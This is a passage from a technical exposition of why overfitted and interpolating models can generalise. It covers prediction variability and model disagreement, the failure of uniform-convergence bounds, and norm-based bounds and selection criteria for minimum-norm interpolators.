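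Expressed information, V, measures what reaches the predictions. Imagine retraining the learner on many fresh samples and recording its prediction at one new input x. V(x) is the entropy of those predictions. It is zero if every sample leads to the same class, and one bit if the two classes are equally common. With two classes, let π(x) be the share of samples whose prediction at x differs from the most common one, and η(x) the probability of the first class. If the most common prediction is right everywhere, the excess error is exactly the average of

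|2η(x) − 1|·π(x),

and V(x) rises with π(x). If the most common prediction is wrong at x, then 1 − π(x) takes the place of π(x), and stable predictions are a disadvantage.

Nikolaou's running example has one informative feature with eight values and 16 irrelevant binary features. Labels are flipped with probability 20% or 10%, depending on the informative feature, so the irreducible error is 15%. With 4,096 training examples, each of the five learners in the table stores about 2,437 bits of label noise. Training error is 0.1% rather than zero because a few identical training inputs have conflicting labels.

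| Learner | Expressed information (bits) | Excess error | Disagreement, separate samples | Disagreement, same sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise and smooth | 0.007 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 6.4% | 17.0% | 8.0% |
| One nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 12.5% | 29.5% | 0% |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.660 | 13.1% | 30.6% | 10.3% |

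The first learner returns the stored label for a training input and, for any other input, the majority label among training examples with the same value of the informative feature. The construction is artificial, but it shows that a model can memorise all the noise in its training labels with almost no effect on its predictions for new inputs.

### Disagreement between trained models

The last two columns give the share of new inputs on which two copies of a learner disagree. They come from a separate run with ten copies of each learner. In one column the copies are trained on independent samples, and in the other they are trained on the same sample and differ only in their random seeds.

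Jiang and others reported in 2022 that the disagreement between two networks trained with different seeds is close to their test error. Nikolaou shows that this cannot hold in general. With one nearest neighbour, each prediction is the noisy label of a nearby training point, so two copies trained on independent samples disagree about as often as a prediction disagrees with a fresh label (29.5% against a test error of 27.3%). A random forest averages out the noise, so its copies disagree on only 1.4% of inputs, while its test error is 15.4%, nearly all of it irreducible. Disagreement between copies trained on independent samples therefore tracks the excess error, if the most common prediction is usually right. Copies trained on the same sample share its wrong labels, and if the method has no randomness, they never disagree.

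This matters when there is only one dataset. Five-fold cross-validation produces five models, but any two of them share most of their training labels. Four of the five train on any given mislabelled example, so if they are nearest-neighbour models, those four can agree on the same wrong answer. Nikolaou instead trains two copies of a model on disjoint halves of the data and measures V from their predictions on unlabelled inputs.

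The main test used 15 datasets of at most 2,000 points each, with three kinds of added label noise and five random seeds, for 225 cases. The task was to choose among six flexible learners, including a random forest, a full-depth tree and a small neural network. The table gives the average regret, which is the chosen learner's error on correctly labelled test data minus the best learner's error.

| Selection method | Regret, percentage points | Relative computing cost |
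|---|---|---|
| Holding out 20% of the data | 1.36 | 1.00 |
| Two-fold cross-validation | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.56 | 4.99 |
| V from two disjoint halves | 0.55 | 1.25 |
| V from five overlapping folds | 1.01 | 5.05 |
| V from two halves, with consensus | 0.33 | 2.39 |

The last method adds an estimate of how often a learner's typical prediction is wrong, based on how often it differs from the consensus of 19 learners. Choosing at random would have given a regret of 8.5 points.

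V fails when the candidates include rigid learners. A model that predicts the same class for every input shows no variation in its predictions but may be useless. Among all 19 learners, some of them heavily regularised, choosing by V from two halves gave a regret of 7.5 points, against 2.0 for five-fold cross-validation. Removing the learners that did not interpolate still left a regret of 4.6 points, because under label noise the best learner was usually one of those removed.

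Asymmetric label noise is the other stated failure. If 30% of the labels in class 0 are changed to class 1 and none the other way, an input's noisy labels are mostly class 1 whenever its true probability of being class 1 exceeds 29%. All good learners then move their boundaries to the same wrong place, and neither V nor agreement between learners can detect the error. Under class-dependent noise, V from two halves had a regret of 1.21 points, slightly worse than 1.00 for five-fold cross-validation.

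All the experiments used small datasets and small networks. Training on half the data could also give misleading results near an interpolation threshold, for the same reason that five-fold cross-validation can. V can rank learners but doesn't estimate their test error, which also includes irreducible error.

### Why bounds over a whole class of models fail

A generalisation bound is meant to guarantee a limit on test error rather than estimate it. The classical approach is uniform convergence, which bounds the largest gap between training and test error over a class of models, so the bound applies to whichever model training selects from that class. Because an interpolator has zero training error, a bound on the gap is also a bound on its test error.

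The random-label experiment showed that the class of all functions a large network can represent is too big for uniform convergence to give an informative bound on test error. A natural response was to shrink the class to the models that training produces. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed examples in which the bound is uninformative even for this class, the smallest that could be used.

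In their linear example, one part of each input indicates the class and the rest is noise in a very large number of dimensions. The trained classifier uses the first part correctly but has also memorised the noise in every training input. The noise in a new input is nearly perpendicular to all the memorised noise, so the classifier is almost always right. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input, while keeping the labels, gives an equally likely dataset, but the memorised noise makes the original classifier get every input in it wrong. A bound that holds for typical datasets and all the classifiers they produce must cover this classifier on the altered dataset, where its error is 1. Even if its test error is below ε, the bound on the gap must therefore be larger than 1 − ε.

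Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a wide ReLU network trained to separate two concentric spheres. They also observed that several published bounds for neural networks got larger as the training set grew, while test error fell.

The same device works in regression. In the earlier example with 1,000 training examples, ten strong directions and 100,000 weak ones, the minimum-norm interpolator has a test error of 1.06 at an SNR of 5, including σ² = 1. If we flip the sign of the weak features in the training inputs, the weak coefficients' contribution to each prediction changes sign, so each prediction misses its label by twice that contribution. The average squared error on this altered dataset is about 4.1, which exceeds the test error by about 3. A uniform bound therefore cannot guarantee a test error below 3, even though the fit is within 6% of the optimum.

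Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of Model-dependent Generalization Bounds for Least-norm Interpolation*, study bounds on the excess error that are computed from the fitted model, the number of examples n and the confidence level, such as bounds based on the norm of the coefficients. They show that any valid bound of this type, under a mild condition on how it changes with n, must sometimes stay above a constant while the true excess error of the minimum-norm interpolator goes to zero. The argument pairs a benign distribution with another that yields similar fitted models but much larger excess errors. A bound that depends on the data only through the fitted model has to be large in both cases. Leave-one-out estimates are not subject to this theorem, because they also use the training inputs and labels.

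Information-theoretic bounds have a related problem. They bound the gap using the information that the model retains about its training sample. Nikolaou points out that for an interpolator this is at least n·H(Y|X), so the information per example does not shrink with more data. The bounds are still valid, since the true gap does not vanish with noisy labels either, but they cannot distinguish a benign interpolator from a harmful one.

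### Bounds for low-norm interpolators

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, study a regression model that, like the worked example, has a few signal features and very many weak ones. They first confirm that no two-sided uniform bound can prove that the test error approaches σ², even if the class of models is tailored to the algorithm and the distribution.

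The bound is even worse for the class of all coefficient vectors whose norm is at most that of the interpolator. The interpolator's squared norm is of order σ²n/T, where T is the total variance of the weak features, and the error in the sample covariance matrix is of order √(T/n). The largest gap between training and test error in this class is of the order of their product, σ²√(n/T), which grows as T/n goes to zero. But T/n must go to zero for the fit to preserve the signal, so the bound diverges when overfitting is benign.

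They fix this by considering only vectors in the class that fit the actual training data exactly. The reversed dataset no longer matters, because the fit has a large training error on it. In their model, every interpolator whose norm is at most α times the minimum has a test error of at most α²σ² in the limit. At α = 1 the limit is σ², which proves that the minimum-norm interpolator is consistent.

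Koehler, Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended this to general Gaussian features. Apart from a factor that tends to 1, their bound for an interpolator b is

test error ≤ ‖b‖²·T/n.

In the worked example, the squared norm of the interpolator is about 14.5 and T/n is 0.1, so the bound is 1.45, compared with a true test error of 1.06. For interpolators with up to twice that norm, the bound is 5.8, and there is an exact fit with about that much test error.

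*Optimistic Rates* (2021), by the same four researchers, removes the restriction to exact fits. In its simplest form, again apart from a factor near 1, the bound is

√(test error) ≤ √(training error) + ‖b‖·√(T/n).

At zero training error this is the previous bound. It is called "optimistic" because it tightens when the training error is small. It is still only an upper bound, so using it to compare two models can be misleading. Least squares on the ten strong features alone has a test error of 1.01, which is lower than the interpolator's, but its training error of 0.99 and squared norm of 5 give a bound of about 2.9.

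*Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models* (Yang, Bai and Mei, 2021) calculates three quantities exactly for random-features regression: the test error of the minimum-norm interpolator, the largest gap between training and test error over all models up to a given norm, and the largest test error over interpolators up to that norm. In one setting, the largest gap over all models diverges, while the largest test error over interpolators stays finite. In another, both give useful bounds, but the bound over interpolators needs fewer examples for the same accuracy. Restricting the bound to interpolators therefore also works for some models that are not linear in their inputs, although the first layer here is still random and fixed.

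### Growth of the norm when new points arrive

All these bounds assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, give an inequality that needs no distribution at all. Let f be the minimum-norm fit to the training points and g the minimum-norm fit to the training points and some new points together. Then

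average squared error of f on the new points ≤ D²·(‖g‖² − ‖f‖²).

The proof uses the difference g − f, which is zero at every training point and equals the error of f at each new point. If D² is the largest mean square, over the new points, of any function of norm 1 that is zero at the training points, then the mean squared error of f on the new points is at most D²‖g − f‖². Since f is the fit to the training points with the smallest norm, it is perpendicular to g − f, so ‖g − f‖² = ‖g‖² − ‖f‖² by Pythagoras' theorem. Raginsky and Recht trace versions of the result to work on function approximation in the 1950s and 1960s.

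Liang and Recht (2021) showed in *Interpolating Classifiers Make Few Mistakes* that the inequality is an equality for a single new point. D is then the distance from the new input to the span of the training inputs. For the two farms above, the fit to the first has a squared norm of 6.25, and adding the second raises it by 0.0099, to about 6.26. The squared distance is 1.01, and multiplying it by this increase gives 0.01, the square of the error of 0.1 found earlier. In a leave-one-out calculation, D² is 1/(K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, so the shortcut and the norm-growth identity are equivalent.

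In the case with 1,000 training examples, each new example raises the squared norm by about 0.0106, and its squared distance from the span is about 100. Multiplying these two numbers gives the test error, 1.06.

The norm growth depends on the new labels, so the inequality can't be used to predict test error without an assumption about them. Raginsky and Recht assume that some function f* fits every possible example exactly and that every input has length at most R. The squared norm then never exceeds ‖f*‖². Summing the growth over successive examples shows that the expected squared error is at most R²‖f*‖²/n for at least one sample size up to n.

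Label noise rules out such a function and makes the expected squared error on each new example at least σ². For inputs of length at most R, the expected squared norm must therefore grow by at least σ²/R² per example, so the bound obtained by adding up this growth never falls below σ². Liang and Recht acknowledge that norms may grow rapidly in regression. They concentrate on classification and give several models of the data in which the norm grows slowly.

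For maximum-margin classifiers, Raginsky and Recht prove that the share of leave-one-out mistakes is at most

R²/(n·m²),

where m is the margin of the classifier fitted to all n examples. With inputs of length 1, a margin of 0.05 and 10,000 examples, that is at most 4%. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had the result in 1974 for independent examples, but the inequality holds for any separable dataset. Only the step from leave-one-out mistakes to future mistakes requires the examples to be drawn independently from one distribution.

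### A criterion that combines norm and geometry

A small norm alone is a poor guide when models use different features, because doubling every feature halves the coefficients without changing any prediction. Hu and Hodgkinson (2026), in *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators*, study a criterion that corrects for this. For minimum-norm interpolation it is

log‖β̂‖² + (1/n)·log det(XXᵀ) − log n,

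and lower values are better. The first term is the regularisation term. The second is the sharpness term, which measures how strongly the training loss responds to changes in the coefficients. Doubling the features lowers the first term by log 4 and raises the second by log 4.

The formula comes from Bayesian model comparison. Suppose that the coefficients are independent Gaussian variables with variance τ and that the labels have no noise. The labels are then jointly Gaussian with covariance τK, and minus twice the log of their probability density is

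yᵀK⁻¹y/τ + n·log τ + log det K + constant.

Since yᵀK⁻¹y equals ‖β̂‖², the best τ is ‖β̂‖²/n. Substituting this value and dividing by n gives the criterion, up to a constant. The 2023 paper that introduced the criterion already included this case. Hu and Hodgkinson derive versions for fits that minimise other norms, including the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

The criterion was tested on eight datasets, mostly of images, with random Fourier features (sines and cosines of random combinations of the inputs). As the number of features varied beyond the interpolation threshold, the rank correlation between the criterion and the test error of minimum-norm fits was 1.00 on six datasets, 0.98 on one and 0.80 on the last. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the regularisation term alone fell almost without exception as the number of features grew. Where the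 criterion and the test error both fell steadily, counting features would have ranked the models equally well. Polynomial regression on one of the datasets was a harder test, because larger models did not keep improving. The criterion also stopped falling there and roughly followed the test error.

The formulas for uncorrelated features provide another check on the criterion. At an SNR of 5, with r² fixed, the criterion is lowest at γ ≈ 1.6, while the excess error beyond the interpolation threshold is lowest at γ ≈ 1.81. Choosing γ = 1.6 would give an excess error of 3.54 instead of 3.47. At an SNR of 1, both the criterion and the excess error keep falling as γ grows. The criterion therefore ranks these interpolators well without held-out labels, but it can't show that all of them predict worse than the null predictor at an SNR of 1, because it only compares exact fits with one another.
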